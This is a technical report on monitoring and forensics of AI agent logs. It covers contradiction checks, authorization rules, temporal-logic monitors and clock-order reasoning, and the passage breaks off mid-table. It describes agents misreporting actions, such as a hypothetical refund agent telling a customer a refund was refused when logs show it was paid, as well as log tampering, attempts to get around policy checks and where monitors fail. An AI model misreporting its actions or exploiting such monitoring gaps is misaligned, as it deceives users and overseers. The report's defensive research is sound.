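# Contradictions in Agent Action Records as Signals for Monitoring and Forensics

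## What an agent's action record is and when it contradicts itself

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools, such as a shell, a database or a payment service. Agents leave records of what they asked to do, what they had permission to do, what ran and what they told their users. Engineers, auditors and security investigators read those records to find the step that failed, check whether the agent kept to its permissions, or trace an attacker. Some records contradict themselves, meaning that their entries cannot all be true. For example, one entry marks an action as denied and another marks the same action as complete, or a result has an earlier timestamp than its request. A program can search for such contradictions with little computation, but it is harder to tell how much they reveal about an agent that misbehaves or that an attacker controls.

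Computer forensics investigators faced contradictory records before language-model agents existed. Marrington, Baggili and colleagues (2011) warned that the timelines investigators piece together from system logs and file traces may be inconsistent and contradictory. They wrote a program, CAT Detect, to find the inconsistencies, and used it in experiments with deliberate tampering. An agent's record adds a complication because a language model contributes to it and may misdescribe its own actions.

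### How an agent acts and who writes it down

The model inside an agent cannot run anything itself. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explains in its programmer documentation that in a tool call, the model outputs a request for a tool, the customer's application runs the tool and returns the result, and the model then continues. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, each request has a unique identifier, the name of the tool and an input, and the identifier later links the result to the request.

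The harness is the program around the model. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) uses the word for all code that executes between model calls. This code reads the model's tool requests, runs them, formats the results, assembles the next prompt and manages memory. People often say "agent" for the model and the harness together, but it helps to separate them when reading records, because the model chooses the actions while the harness carries them out and usually writes the record.

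A record can hold five things about one action:

- The request is the tool call that the model asks for, with its arguments. The model produces it and the harness writes it down.
- The permission decision is the "allow" or "deny" that applies to the call. A person may give it by pressing a button, in which case the harness usually logs the answer. A separate policy service may also give it. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a service of this kind from Amazon's cloud business, which intercepts each call at a gateway outside the agent's code and logs every decision.
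- The execution is the running of the call. The harness normally logs it, together with whatever the tool returned.
- The effect is the change in some outside system, such as a payment or a new row in a database. That system keeps its own entry.
- The report is what the agent tells its user. The model composes it and the harness stores it.

Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, log decisions, generated calls, dispatched calls and changes of state separately to find the first point at which a decision stopped governing what happened. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) calls for records that also connect each action to the relevant policy, the data it touched and any validation or escalation. Existing logs record less than this. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies and found that logging tools commonly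 keep inputs, outputs and running times, but fewer keep the permissions that governed an action.

The writer of an entry is the component or party that creates it, and that writer could have written it falsely. Shah and Kathrotia want harness code to write the record, in a store that the agent cannot modify, since the model may misreport what it read or why it acted. This protects the record from the model but not from the harness, and they leave a compromised harness out of scope. In practice, there is rarely a second writer whose entries could be used to check the harness's. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that the harness was the only writer in all of them.

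### A refund with three contradictions

Suppose that a shop's customer-service agent can issue refunds, subject to a policy service. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives a rule of the sort such a service might apply: it permits a refund only if the user is "John" and the amount is below $500. Under that rule a request for $480 passes on the amount and can still fail on the user. One such request leaves these entries:

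| Time | Writer | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Harness | The agent asks to refund $480 |
| 10:02:12 | Policy service | Denied |
| 10:02:14 | Harness (tool log) | Refund call: success |
| 10:02:10 | Payment gateway | Refund issued |
| none | Agent | Message to the customer: refund refused |

The policy service denied the call at 10:02:12, but the tool log records it as succeeding two seconds later. The gateway's timestamp for the refund is one second earlier than the agent's request. The agent told the customer that there would be no refund, but the tool log and the gateway both record that it went through. This report calls these three contradictions "denied yet executed", "effect before request" and "report against action", respectively. The agent's message agrees with the policy service's denial, so a reviewer who compared only those two entries would find nothing wrong.

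Denied-yet-executed cases occur in real software. Deng and colleagues replayed public workflows built with n8n, a tool for automating business tasks, and compared what each did after a reviewer chose Approve with what it did after Reject. Of the 59 workflows that allowed a fair comparison, four carried out the protected action after a Reject. Three never checked the reviewer's answer. One of these sent a customer a response, one queued a video for production, and one published a social media post. The fourth followed its rejection branch, but that branch wrote "Status=Approved". No language model took part in these replays, so none of the four cases came from an agent disobeying the reviewer.

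### What a contradiction proves

A consistency rule is a statement that every correct record must satisfy, for example "nothing runs after a denial without a new approval". A contradiction is a set of entries that cannot all be true if the consistency rules and their assumptions hold. The second half of that definition is easy to forget. Write D for the policy service's denial, X for the successful execution in the tool log, R for the rule just quoted and A for the assumptions behind it: that both entries concern the same call, that the record holds every approval, and that a denial really blocks. These cannot all hold together, so at least one of them is false:

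D ∧ X ∧ R ∧ A → ⊥, and therefore ¬D ∨ ¬X ∨ ¬R ∨ ¬A.

A contradiction doesn't show which entry or assumption is false, and it may well be an assumption. For instance, Amazon's policy service has a log-only mode that evaluates calls without blocking them. *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy*, a post on the engineering blog of the cloud company Classmethod, shows that in this mode the log entries for calls the policy would allow and calls it would deny look identical, and both end in success. An investigator who combined that log with a separate list of policy verdicts would find denied calls that ran. Every entry would be true, and the contradiction would come from the false assumption that denied calls are blocked.

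Several contradictions together provide more information than one. In the refund example, "denied yet executed" involves the denial and the tool log, while "effect before request" involves the request and the gateway's timestamp. These pairs share no entry, so at least two entries must be wrong if the rules and assumptions hold. However, all three contradictions depend on the assumption that every entry concerns the same refund.

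Cohen (2013) urges similar caution in the forensic paper *Measuring Inconsistency Methods for Evidentiary Value*. He accepts that inconsistent records "cannot all be true", but warns that records can appear inconsistent when all of them are correct. In his example, an office badge reader records an employee entering at 08:05, while the central log server records the door opening at 08:02:12. The two records are consistent because the badge reader rounds its times up to the next five minutes. Two login times 16 seconds apart may also both be correct if one marks the start of the login and the other marks when the computer accepted the password. Cohen proposes rebuilding the system and running experiments to try to reconcile the records. If enough experiments fail, the claims are refuted as a set. If one succeeds, the records are not inconsistent, though they may still be wrong for another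 reason.

A contradiction does not prove tampering, which means deliberate alteration or forgery of the record. Heinzl and Nissl (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of how intrusion detectors reason about time, describe an intruder who rewrites a file's time attributes. If a trusted audit log captured the last write, the file's modification time will contradict it. Heinzl and Nissl still require the investigator to rule out clock error, confusion with another file and harmless programs that preserve old timestamps before counting the mismatch as evidence of manipulation. A record without contradictions may also be false, because a forged sequence of times can be consistent.

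An anomaly is an entry or pattern that is unusual but possible. Five refunds of $490 to $499 in one afternoon, under a $500 limit, would be an anomaly. They may be worth checking, but each could be a genuine refund. A refund of $520 that the policy service marked as permitted under the same limit would be a contradiction, provided the limit was in force at the time. Detectors that learn normal behaviour from data look for anomalies, and Heinzl and Nissl point out that their output is a statistical score with no derivation behind it. A contradiction comes with a derivation that shows which entries, rule and assumptions produce it.

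Whether a record is contradictory or merely unusual depends on whether the rule it breaks states a necessity or a habit. A result must follow its request, so a record that shows the result first contradicts itself. If the rule is that refunds take at least three seconds, a faster refund is only unusual, because the rule describes a habit. Past records cannot turn a habit into a necessity. Cohen makes this point about unusual orderings of log entries. If an analyst finds no earlier instance in the history, that confirms only that the records normally agree, not that anyone altered them or lied.

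### Rule kept, rule broken, undecidable

Checking a rule against a record gives one of three verdicts, which this report calls "rule kept", "rule broken" and "undecidable". *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists three corresponding outcomes for a machine-checkable policy: comply, violate and undecidable from the record.

Their example of the last is an agent that queries customer records and then sends an email. The log records both actions, but it doesn't show that the agent first tried to send a different email, a policy check blocked it, the agent changed the content, and a person approved the second attempt. An auditor cannot tell from the surviving entries whether the run was clean or the agent tried to get around the policy. Nian and colleagues also prove that if a rule needs a certain field and none of the relevant entries contains it, the rule is undecidable, however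 many events the log holds. Without the policy service's log in the refund example, nobody can decide whether the refund ran after a denial. The effect-before-request check still works, since it needs only the request and the gateway's entry.

Undecidable cases are common in the data that researchers use to test agent security. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) searched three public collections of recorded runs for explicit approvals and found none in 6,899 runs from AgentDojo, six in 483 attack chains from STAC and two in 571 records from R-Judge. None of the collections had real timestamps, so rules about elapsed time could not be checked. When the researchers applied five rules of the form "a risky action needs an earlier approval" to AgentDojo, the rules flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs, because every risky action counted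 as unapproved when no approvals were recorded. A checker that treats a missing field as a broken rule will produce many such false alarms.

A verdict of "rule broken" assumes that the entries are true. If one of them is false, the rule may have held. The verdict can also change as entries arrive. Suppose that a manager overrode the denial at 10:02:13, but the approval reached the central log an hour late. The check returns "rule broken" for the refund until the approval arrives, and "rule kept" afterwards. Heinzl and Nissl therefore say that anyone reasoning from timestamps should specify, among other things, a policy on when a verdict is final and when it is provisional.

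### Five kinds of contradiction

The smallest contradictions occur within a single entry. Each entry in the log that Classmethod published has an error flag and a text message. When a call is denied, the flag is true and the message contains the words "Tool Execution Denied". An entry with the same words but a false flag would contradict itself, and a program could detect this from that entry alone.

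A contradiction between entries involves at least two of them, such as a denial and a later success, or a reviewer's "Reject" and a status of "Approved". A contradiction between clocks arises when timestamps from different machines put events in an impossible order, as the gateway's 10:02:10 and the harness's 10:02:11 do. Whether the records really conflict in such a case depends on how closely the two clocks agree.

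An agent's report contradicts its action when what the agent says differs from what happened. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the standard example of a booking agent that may finish with "Your flight has been booked", when the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. In the refund example, the agent instead denies an action that two other entries confirm.

The last kind of contradiction is between two writers' records of the same events. The kinds overlap, since an action recorded as denied yet executed is a contradiction between entries that also involves two writers. But some faults show up only when a second record exists. Dai and colleagues distinguish three such faults: a record can omit something, change it or add something that never happened. They found an omission in SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks that accepts one tool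 call per turn. When the model sent three calls in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and asked for a single call, but saved neither the reply nor the rejection in its record. Every entry in that record is true and none conflicts with another. The researchers noticed the gap only because they had kept a separate log of the traffic between the harness and the model.

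## Writing the rules a record must satisfy and recording the fields they need

A person can understand a company policy such as "refunds need approval", but a program needs a more precise rule to check it against a log. The rule must specify whether it applies to the agent's request, the running of the call or the movement of money, which are separate events. It must also specify whether an approval covers a single call or every refund that day, and whether the approval still holds if the amount changes. The rule can only use fields that the log contains, and the log might not include approvals at all.

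Classifying tools by name can cause errors. Kekatos and colleagues sorted tools into classes, such as payments and deletions, by searching their names for keywords. One keyword for approvals, "ack", also matched unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack, and the search classed some tools that only read data as approvals or payments. They then corrected the keywords without changing the rules. On AgentDojo, a public collection of recorded agent runs, the rules then flagged 70.1% of successful attacks, up from 61.6%, and 29.3% of harmless runs, down from 31.7%.

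### Five families of rules

Many useful rules fall into one of five families. In the formal statements below, "c < r" means entry c comes before entry r, and "last decision" means the most recent "allow" or "deny" before the call ran.

| Family | Formal statement | In plain words | Fields needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing | For every result r there is exactly one call c with id(c) = id(r) and c < r | Every result has a call | Call identifier, order |
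| Authorization | For every execution x, the last decision on (id(x), args(x)) = allow | Every execution has a matching approval that still stands | Call identifier, arguments, decision, order |
| State | For every write w, status(account(w)) ≠ closed at the time of w | No write to a closed account | Account, openings and closings, order |
| Quantity | For every payment p, at all times, Σ refunds(p) ≤ amount(p) | Refunds do not exceed the payment | Payment identifier, amounts |
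| Uniqueness | For all executions x and y, if grant(x) = grant(y) then x = y | One grant, one use | Grant identifier |

Pairing rules are the easiest to check because tool calls already have identifiers that link each result to its request. While a run is in progress, the rule that every call has a result is harder to apply than the rule that every result has a call, since a missing result may still arrive.

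A state rule depends on something that happened earlier and still holds. Kekatos and colleagues wrote a short log for an imaginary smart building, in which the temperature setting may go above 28 only while maintenance mode is on. To check this, a program must track whether anyone has switched maintenance mode off since it last came on. With this rule and two others, their checker flagged all six violations in the log and none of the seven permitted actions.

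Quantity rules catch cases in which each action looks acceptable on its own. If a customer paid $480 and the agent refunds $300 twice, both refunds are under the $500 limit from the earlier example and both may have approvals, but they total $600, which is more than the customer paid.

Uniqueness rules need grants, which are recorded permissions that an authorization service issues for specific actions. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, describes a kind of grant called a transaction token. Each token has a unique transaction identifier, and nobody can use it for another transaction or for the same transaction with a different amount. If the log keeps that identifier, a program can look for two refunds that rely on the same token.

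Breaking one of these rules does not always produce a contradiction. If the payment gateway refuses any refund larger than the payment, a log that shows such a refund cannot be right. If the gateway has no such limit, the log may be accurate and the shop may have lost money. The rule is useful in both cases, but an investigator needs to know whether anything enforced it.

### The denied-yet-executed check

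The check for "denied yet executed" applies the authorization rule to one execution at a time:

1. Find the decisions that have the same call identifier as the execution. If the execution has no identifier, return "undecidable".
2. Keep the decisions whose arguments match the ones that ran. If either side lacks its arguments, return "undecidable".
3. Take the last of these decisions before the execution began. If the order is unclear, return "undecidable".
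4. Return "rule kept" if that decision is an approval and "rule broken" if it is a denial. If no decision is left, return "rule broken" when the log of decisions is complete and "undecidable" when it may not be.

In the refund example, suppose every entry has the identifier "refund-17" and the policy service's denial includes the amount. The execution is the tool log's entry at 10:02:14, which records a successful refund of $480. Step 1 finds one decision, the denial at 10:02:12. Its amount is also $480, so step 2 keeps it. It is the only decision before 10:02:14, so step 3 selects it, and step 4 returns "rule broken".

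Small changes to the record would change this verdict. If the denial had no amount, the check would stop at step 2 with "undecidable", because the policy service might have denied a different version of the call. If the policy service's log were missing, step 4 would return "undecidable".

Another weakness of the tool log is that it records only when the refund succeeded, and the refund must have started earlier. If the harness sent it at 10:02:11 without waiting for a decision, the denial arrived after the refund had started. The rule is still broken if the log of decisions is complete, because nobody had approved the refund when it started. But the fault is then that the harness doesn't wait for decisions, which needs a different repair from a harness that ignores them. An investigator can tell these faults apart if the log records both the start and the end of each call. The times also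 come from two machines, so the order of events in the records depends on how well their clocks agree.

The check takes little computing time. A program can read the log once, in order, and keep a table of the latest decision for each combination of identifier and arguments. Each decision updates the table and each execution requires a lookup, so the running time is proportional to the number of entries, n, or O(n). A log of a million entries takes about a million steps, whereas searching back through the whole log for each of 100,000 executions could take up to 100 billion. If the entries come from several writers, the program must first sort them, which takes O(n log n).

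The program checks the other families in the same pass. It keeps a list of calls that have no result yet, the current status of each account, a running total of refunds for each payment and a list of used grants. Memory use grows with the number of calls, accounts, payments and grants, so a long-running monitor needs a rule for when it can delete old entries.

### Retries, changed arguments and overrides

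The check above uses the last decision before a call ran. A simpler rule, "a call that has received a denial never runs", would produce false alarms. Suppose the policy service denies a refund because it cannot reach its user database, then approves the same request a few seconds later, and the refund runs. The simpler rule would flag the refund, while the check above returns "rule kept".

Network failures cause another kind of retry. The harness sends an approved refund, the connection drops before the reply arrives, and the harness sends it again. The tool log now shows two executions under one grant, which breaks the uniqueness rule as written in the table. The customer may still have received only one refund, because payment services often let the caller attach a key that marks a repeat as the same request. In that case, the rule should count refunds at the gateway, not attempts in the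 tool log.

Arguments can change between the decision and the execution. If the policy service approves a refund of $48 and the tool log shows $480 under the same identifier, a check that matches only the identifier returns "rule kept". Comparing arguments catches this, but it can also flag harmless differences, such as when a harness writes 480 as 480.00 or fills in a default currency. The rule's author should convert both sides to a standard form and list any fields that may differ. For payments, Kekatos and colleagues propose that an approval should apply to an exact payee and amount, not to payments in general. They could not test this because the recorded runs they used lack the necessary fields.

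An override is a new approval after a denial. If a manager approves the refund at 10:02:13, the last decision before 10:02:14 is an approval and the rule holds. An approval at 10:02:20 comes too late, and the check returns "rule broken". Companies that accept late approvals in emergencies need to write a deadline into the rule, and the verdict stays provisional until the deadline passes.

The rule must also specify whose approval counts. According to Kasselman and colleagues, a user who confirms an action in the agent's own interface has not authorized it unless the confirmation is tied to a grant that the authorization server issued and others can verify. Under such a rule, an "approved" entry without a grant identifier would not cancel a denial.

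### Temporal logic and runtime verification

Writing a separate program for every rule takes work, and each program may contain its own mistakes. Temporal logic provides a shared language for such rules. It adds operators about time, such as "always", "at some earlier point" and "since", to ordinary logic. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for specifying and checking agent behaviour, calls it the dominant specification language for verifying language-model agents. One of the survey's examples, G(¬auth ⇒ ¬access), where G means "always", forbids access to data whenever the agent has not authenticated itself.

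The authorization rule, with its retries and overrides, fits on one line:

□ ∀c, a. ran(c, a) → (¬denied(c, a) S approved(c, a))

The box also means "always", and S means "since". Whenever call c runs with arguments a, that call must have been approved earlier with those arguments and not denied since, which is equivalent to "the last decision was an approval".

Runtime verification uses a program, called a monitor, to check a formula against the events of an actual run. The monitor needs no model of how the agent works. Heinzl and Nissl recommend runtime verification as a supplement for systems that contain a language model, because verifying such systems completely in advance is currently impractical.

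The choice of logic limits which rules an engineer can write. Heinzl and Nissl note that simple past-time logic has no arithmetic, so it cannot directly express a limit on a rate over a rolling window. It cannot directly express rules in the quantity family either, because they need sums. Richer languages can add up values and measure elapsed time. Kekatos and colleagues used one such language, metric first-order temporal logic, with the existing monitor MonPoly. "First-order" means that rules can refer to values such as payees, and "metric" means that they can set time limits. In one example, an agent may export data only if consent is less than 24 hours old. MonPoly accepted an export 12 hours after consent and flagged one 48 hours after it. The researchers wrote this log themselves, so the result shows only that the language can express the rule.

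A monitor can check some rules before a call executes and others only after the agent's run ends. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) gives the example of a rule that every search must eventually lead to a citation. A partial log can't show that this rule is broken, because the citation may still come later. The authorization rule depends only on past events, so a harness can check it before each call and block any call that would break it.

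### What the rules have found in agent runs

The five approval rules of Kekatos and colleagues cover deleting data, switching off protection, moving money, sending data out and changing device settings. The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks in AgentDojo and 71.8% of the attack chains in STAC. In AgentDojo, a rule fired before the harmful call in 52.4% of successful attacks and at that call in 17.7%.

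These numbers are weak evidence about contradictions because AgentDojo contains no approvals, so the rules flagged every risky action. The researchers acknowledge that a list of keywords would have given the same verdicts. The effect is clearest in the banking tasks, where the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs, since those tasks normally involve moving money.

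A rule that uses more of the history works better. When the researchers replaced "every transfer needs an approval" with "every transfer goes to a payee that appeared earlier in the account data", the false alarm rate in banking fell from 44.0% to 24.0%, while detection fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. Those false alarm rates come from only 25 harmless runs. In a larger set of 700 harmless banking runs from many models, the new rule cleared 75 runs that the old one had flagged. It cannot add false alarms, because it only removes flags. The rule assumes that the account data is genuine, so Kekatos and colleagues advise accepting a payee only from the result of a lookup that the agent itself made.

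Three existing monitoring programs, one with a machine-checked proof of correctness, each flagged 347 STAC chains. For rules this simple, the choice of monitor seems to matter much less than which fields are in the log and how tools are classified.

Elkoussy and Perez tested whether rules can improve an agent's behaviour during a run. They gave seven models tasks that require a set procedure, such as calling one tool for even numbers and another for odd ones, and ran each model 360 times in each setting. In one setting, the harness blocked a call that broke a rule and warned the model, but let the call through if the model repeated it. Compliance improved for five of the seven models, most for the weakest, and two strong models did slightly worse. A stricter setting, which ended the run after three violations of the same rule, gave the worst results for four of the seven, because a model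 cannot correct itself after its run has ended.

They also trained a small model with its compliance score as part of the reward. On types of task it had not seen in training, its accuracy rose by 38 percentage points and its compliance by 17.5. The tools in these experiments only did arithmetic, and the models had no reason to break the rules. The results therefore concern models that make mistakes and don't show how well the rules would catch a model trying to evade them.

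*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) offers a stronger guarantee. Its system generates a tool call, checks it against the rules and tries again if it fails, returning an error after a set number of attempts. The paper proves that if no earlier call in the run has broken the rules, any tool call the system returns will follow them too. The proof covers only the sequence of calls that the system tracks, so it cannot rule out a refund that reaches the gateway by another route.

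### Why the fields come first

A monitor cannot check a rule if the log lacks a field the rule needs. Nian and colleagues give a short proof. Let F be the set of fields that a rule needs, and let R be the set of all fields that appear in at least one relevant entry. The rule is decidable only if F ⊆ R, meaning that R includes every needed field. They call this "not a deep result", and it follows almost directly from the definitions. It matters in practice because a single choice in the design of a log can make a whole class of rules undecidable.

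They suggest measuring the share of rules that can be checked from a record. The refund record, with identifiers and amounts added, has enough information to check the pairing and authorization rules. It lacks the account status, original payment amount and grant identifier needed to check the state, quantity and uniqueness rules, so it scores two out of five, or 40%.

This measure is part of a wider framework from Nian and colleagues, in which a sound audit has to establish what the agent did, the context in which it acted, whether it kept the rules, who or what was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. A log can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, a log that records every database call but omits the queries covers all the actions, but nobody can reconstruct them from it. Context is difficult to establish because, when a log shows no approval step,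 either nobody gave approval or nobody recorded it. Nian and colleagues suggest that telling the two apart may require explicit markers for the start and end of each phase, and they treat this as an open problem. The denied-yet-executed check has the same difficulty in step 4, which depends on knowing whether the log of decisions is complete.

Kekatos and colleagues measured what individual fields contribute by starting with a log of the banking runs that contained only the type of action, then adding fields in stages. Adding the recipient made the payee rule possible, and the ratio of the detection rate to the false alarm rate rose from 1.8 to 2.9. They could not evaluate the rules that depend on approval identifiers, timestamps and account states, the fields planned for the next stages, because the runs do not contain them.

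One proposal is to record twelve fields for every event: timestamp, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval identifier, session identifier, the state before, the state after, and the trust domain, which marks how far to trust the source. The harness has all of this information when it calls a tool, so recording it takes little extra work. The list is a good basis for state and authorization rules, but it lacks separate fields for the call identifier and the full arguments, both of which the denied-yet-executed check needs.

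A field for approvals is also useless if nobody has a chance to approve anything. In AgentDojo, the user sends one message and the agent then works alone. Kekatos and colleagues compared it with τ-bench, a collection of customer-service tasks in which the agent must ask the user before it changes anything. In τ-bench, 52.5% of 1,980 runs contained explicit permission before the change, compared with 0.6% of the chains in STAC. However, these permissions appear in the conversation text rather than in a separate field, so a checker would first have to recognise them.

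Recording more fields and checking rules before each call need not slow an agent much. Nian and colleagues report delays for Aegis, a program that members of the same group built to sit between the model and its tools. Aegis reads the arguments of each call, applies the rules, and allows the call, blocks it or passes it to a person. It also writes a signed hash chain, a log in which each entry includes a fingerprint of the previous one, so later edits can be detected. Across 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so the median delay adds less than 1% to that time.

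Aegis stopped all 48 attacks in a test set and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). The same group built the tool and chose the attacks, and Nian and colleagues note that independent replication would strengthen the evidence. The delay result is more reliable because it depends less on the choice of attacks. The tests covered only rules about structure, such as "this tool needs prior approval". A rule such as "do not reveal anything that could identify the customer" depends on the meaning of the text, so no list of fields makes it checkable in the same way.

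### What laws and standards require

Few rules oblige companies to record these fields. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and monitor the system after release. These duties apply from 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I.

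Article 12 specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the events to log depend on the system's purpose. The article doesn't mention approvals, call identifiers or arguments. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even the usual logs of inputs, outputs, timestamps and tool calls are insufficient where people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from unclear delegation or weak oversight.

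Technical standards may fill in some of the detail. According to its abstract, the draft international standard ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, describes common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events. The abstract mentions no particular fields or rules for comparing entries. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the draft had reached its final-draft stage and that a European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, had gone out for comment, so neither was final at that point.

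The IETF draft by Kasselman and colleagues comes closest to what the authorization rule needs. Its July 2026 version requires logs that show tampering, and sets minimum contents for each audit event:

- the agent's identity and the user or system it acts for
- the tool or resource, the action requested and the decision
- a timestamp and an identifier that links related events
- any risk assessment that influenced the decision
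- any withdrawal of permission, with its cause

The draft leaves policy formats and compliance criteria to each organisation. It is still a work in progress. The IETF's working group on software workload identity has adopted it, and a new document, draft-ietf-wimse-aims, replaced the version by Kasselman and colleagues in September 2026.

The minimum list omits a call's arguments, its result, and its effect on the outside system. The draft recommends, but does not require, that operators be able to reconstruct the whole chain of an agent's actions and their results. A shop that logged only the required items would have a record of the refund request and of the denial at 10:02:12, but no entry showing that the refund went through.

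## Checking timestamps and the order of events

Many consistency rules depend on which of two events came first. When one machine records both events, its timestamps usually show the order. The refund example involves several machines. The payment gateway's timestamp for the refund, 10:02:10, is one second earlier than the harness's timestamp for the request. Whether these timestamps contradict each other depends on how far apart the two clocks could have been.

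A computer keeps time with a quartz crystal, and no two crystals run at exactly the same rate. A clock that runs slow by 20 parts per million loses 1.7 seconds a day. Most servers correct their clocks with the Network Time Protocol (NTP). According to Packt's *Clock skew adjustment*, a book chapter on tracing software, NTP can bring servers' clocks to within perhaps a millisecond of each other.

Larger clock errors still occur. colinpaice.blog's *Opentelemetry* (2026) describes a mainframe whose clock was about 26 seconds out. *Was the clock correct?* (Vanini, Hargreaves and colleagues, 2024) lists tampering and failing batteries among the causes, and cites a study of 8,000 internet hosts, a significant number of which did not match standard time. Forensic Focus' *The Reliability Of Clocks As Digital Evidence Under Low Voltage Conditions* reports an experiment in which low voltage moved one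 phone's clock 8 to 12 years into the future.

### Error bounds and impossible timestamps

An error bound is the furthest that a clock's reading can be from the true time. If event A has the timestamp t(A) and its clock has the error bound e(A), then A happened between t(A) − e(A) and t(A) + e(A). The same holds for event B. A provably came before B only if the latest possible time for A is earlier than the earliest possible time for B:

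t(B) − t(A) > e(A) + e(B)

In the refund example, the refund is timestamped 10:02:10 at the gateway, one second before the agent's request at 10:02:11. If the two error bounds add up to 0.3 seconds, the timestamps imply that the refund came before the request that caused it. That is impossible, so the record contradicts itself. If the bounds add up to 2 seconds, the refund may have followed the request, and the check should return "undecidable".

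The bounds must also cover rounding. If both machines drop fractions of a second, the true readings could be 10:02:10.99 and 10:02:11.00, which are too close to determine the order even with bounds of 0.3 seconds. The calculation above therefore assumes that both entries are exact to the millisecond and fall on whole seconds.

Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, worked out how far apart clocks can get when machines correct them by exchanging messages. If a message crosses every link at least once every τ seconds, any two clocks differ by at most about

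ε ≈ d(2κτ + ξ)

Here κ is the largest rate at which a clock drifts, ξ is the largest unpredictable part of a message's delay, and d is the largest number of links between two machines. Suppose two directly connected machines have clocks that drift by up to 20 parts per million and unpredictable delays of up to 10 milliseconds. If they exchange messages every hour, their clocks stay within about 0.15 seconds of each other, and the refund's timestamps are a contradiction. With daily messages, the clocks can be 3.5 seconds apart, so the same timestamps are not enough to establish a contradiction.

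Finding a contradiction between timestamps requires assuming a limit on clock error, so a harness should log its clock's estimated error during the run. Otherwise, an investigator has to estimate it afterwards. Vanini and colleagues suggest looking for "time anchors", items that contain both the machine's own time and a time from a reliable outside source. The difference between the two is the clock's error at that moment. Replies from web services often include the server's time, so a harness can collect anchors by logging that time next to its own.

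Two good anchors don't guarantee that the clock was right between them. In an example from Vanini and colleagues, a file's last access time of 10:02 falls between two anchors, but someone actually opened the file at 15:02, when the clock was five hours slow. They advise investigators to also look for signs of a clock change, such as a system log entry that records one, or a photo named IMG_003 with an earlier creation time than IMG_002.

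### Testing a clock's history

*Hypothesis-Based Investigation of Digital Timestamps* (Willassen, 2008) shows how to test a hypothesis such as "the clock was two hours slow until March". The investigator writes the clock's reading as c(t) = b(t) + d(t), where b is a correct clock and d is the error the hypothesis proposes. Subtracting d from each timestamp gives the corrected times. If any cause then has a later time than its effect, the hypothesis is false.

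His worked example starts from the hypothesis that a computer's clock was always right. One event is timestamped 9 February 2003, but another event that depends on it is timestamped 12 December 2002. The clock cannot have been right throughout, so someone or something must have changed it. The second test is whether any timestamp shows a time that the clock could never have shown. If the hypothesis is that the clock jumped from 14:00 to 15:00, a timestamp of 14:30 that day refutes it.

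These tests can refute a hypothesis about a clock's history but not prove it. A hypothesis consistent with thousands of linked events has more support than one consistent with only three. The links must also be real dependencies, meaning the second event could not have happened without the first. Willassen contrasts this with an earlier definition that also accepted the order of events in the "usual course of business", which may have exceptions.

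The same method works for the refund, with the harness's clock as the reference. Suppose the gateway's clock was slow by a constant amount. The gateway recorded the refund at 10:02:10, but the refund must have followed the request, which the harness recorded at 10:02:11, so the gateway's clock was more than 1 second slow. Now suppose the gateway recorded another refund at 10:05:00.0 and the harness received confirmation of it at 10:05:00.4. The refund must have come before its confirmation, so the gateway's clock was less than 0.4 seconds slow. No constant error fits both refunds, so either the difference between the clocks changed during those three minutes or an entry is false.

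### Order without clocks

Lamport also showed how to put events in order without using clocks. He treats a system as a set of processes, each with its own sequence of events, that send each other messages. His "happened-before" relation, written a → b, follows from three rules:

- If a comes before b in the same process, then a → b.
- If a is the sending of a message and b is its receipt, then a → b.
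- If a → b and b → c, then a → c.

If neither a → b nor b → a holds, the events are concurrent and the record doesn't determine which came first. For example, if a harness calls two services at once, either may finish first without contradiction.

No event can happen before itself. If the arrows in a record form a cycle, at least one entry is false or out of place, however well or badly the clocks were set. Suppose that the policy service approves refunds and the gateway notifies it of each refund it pays. For one refund, the three logs contain these entries, in this order:

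- Harness: receives the approval, then sends the refund order.
- Gateway: receives the refund order, then sends the payment notice.
- Policy service: receives the payment notice, then sends the approval.

The policy service must send the approval before the harness can receive it. The harness then sends the order, the gateway pays and sends its notice, and the policy service receives the notice. But the policy service's log lists receiving the notice before sending the approval. Together, the three logs form a cycle in which the approval would have to happen before itself, although any two of them are consistent. The cycle does not show which log is wrong. The harness may have sent the order before it had approval and then moved the approval earlier in its log, or the policy service may have logged its two events in the wrong order.

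Vector clocks make such comparisons easier. *The meaning of "time" in a distributed system* (Anderson, 2007) dates them to work by Mattern in 1989. Each process keeps a list of counters, one for every process. It adds one to its own counter at each event and attaches the list to every message it sends. The recipient updates each counter in its list to the larger of its current value and the received value, then adds one to its own counter. Event a happened before event b exactly when no counter in a's list is larger than the matching counter in b's and at least one is smaller.

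If the harness really did pay first and receive approval later, the lists would be:

| Event, in true order | Harness | Gateway | Policy service |
|---|---|---|---|
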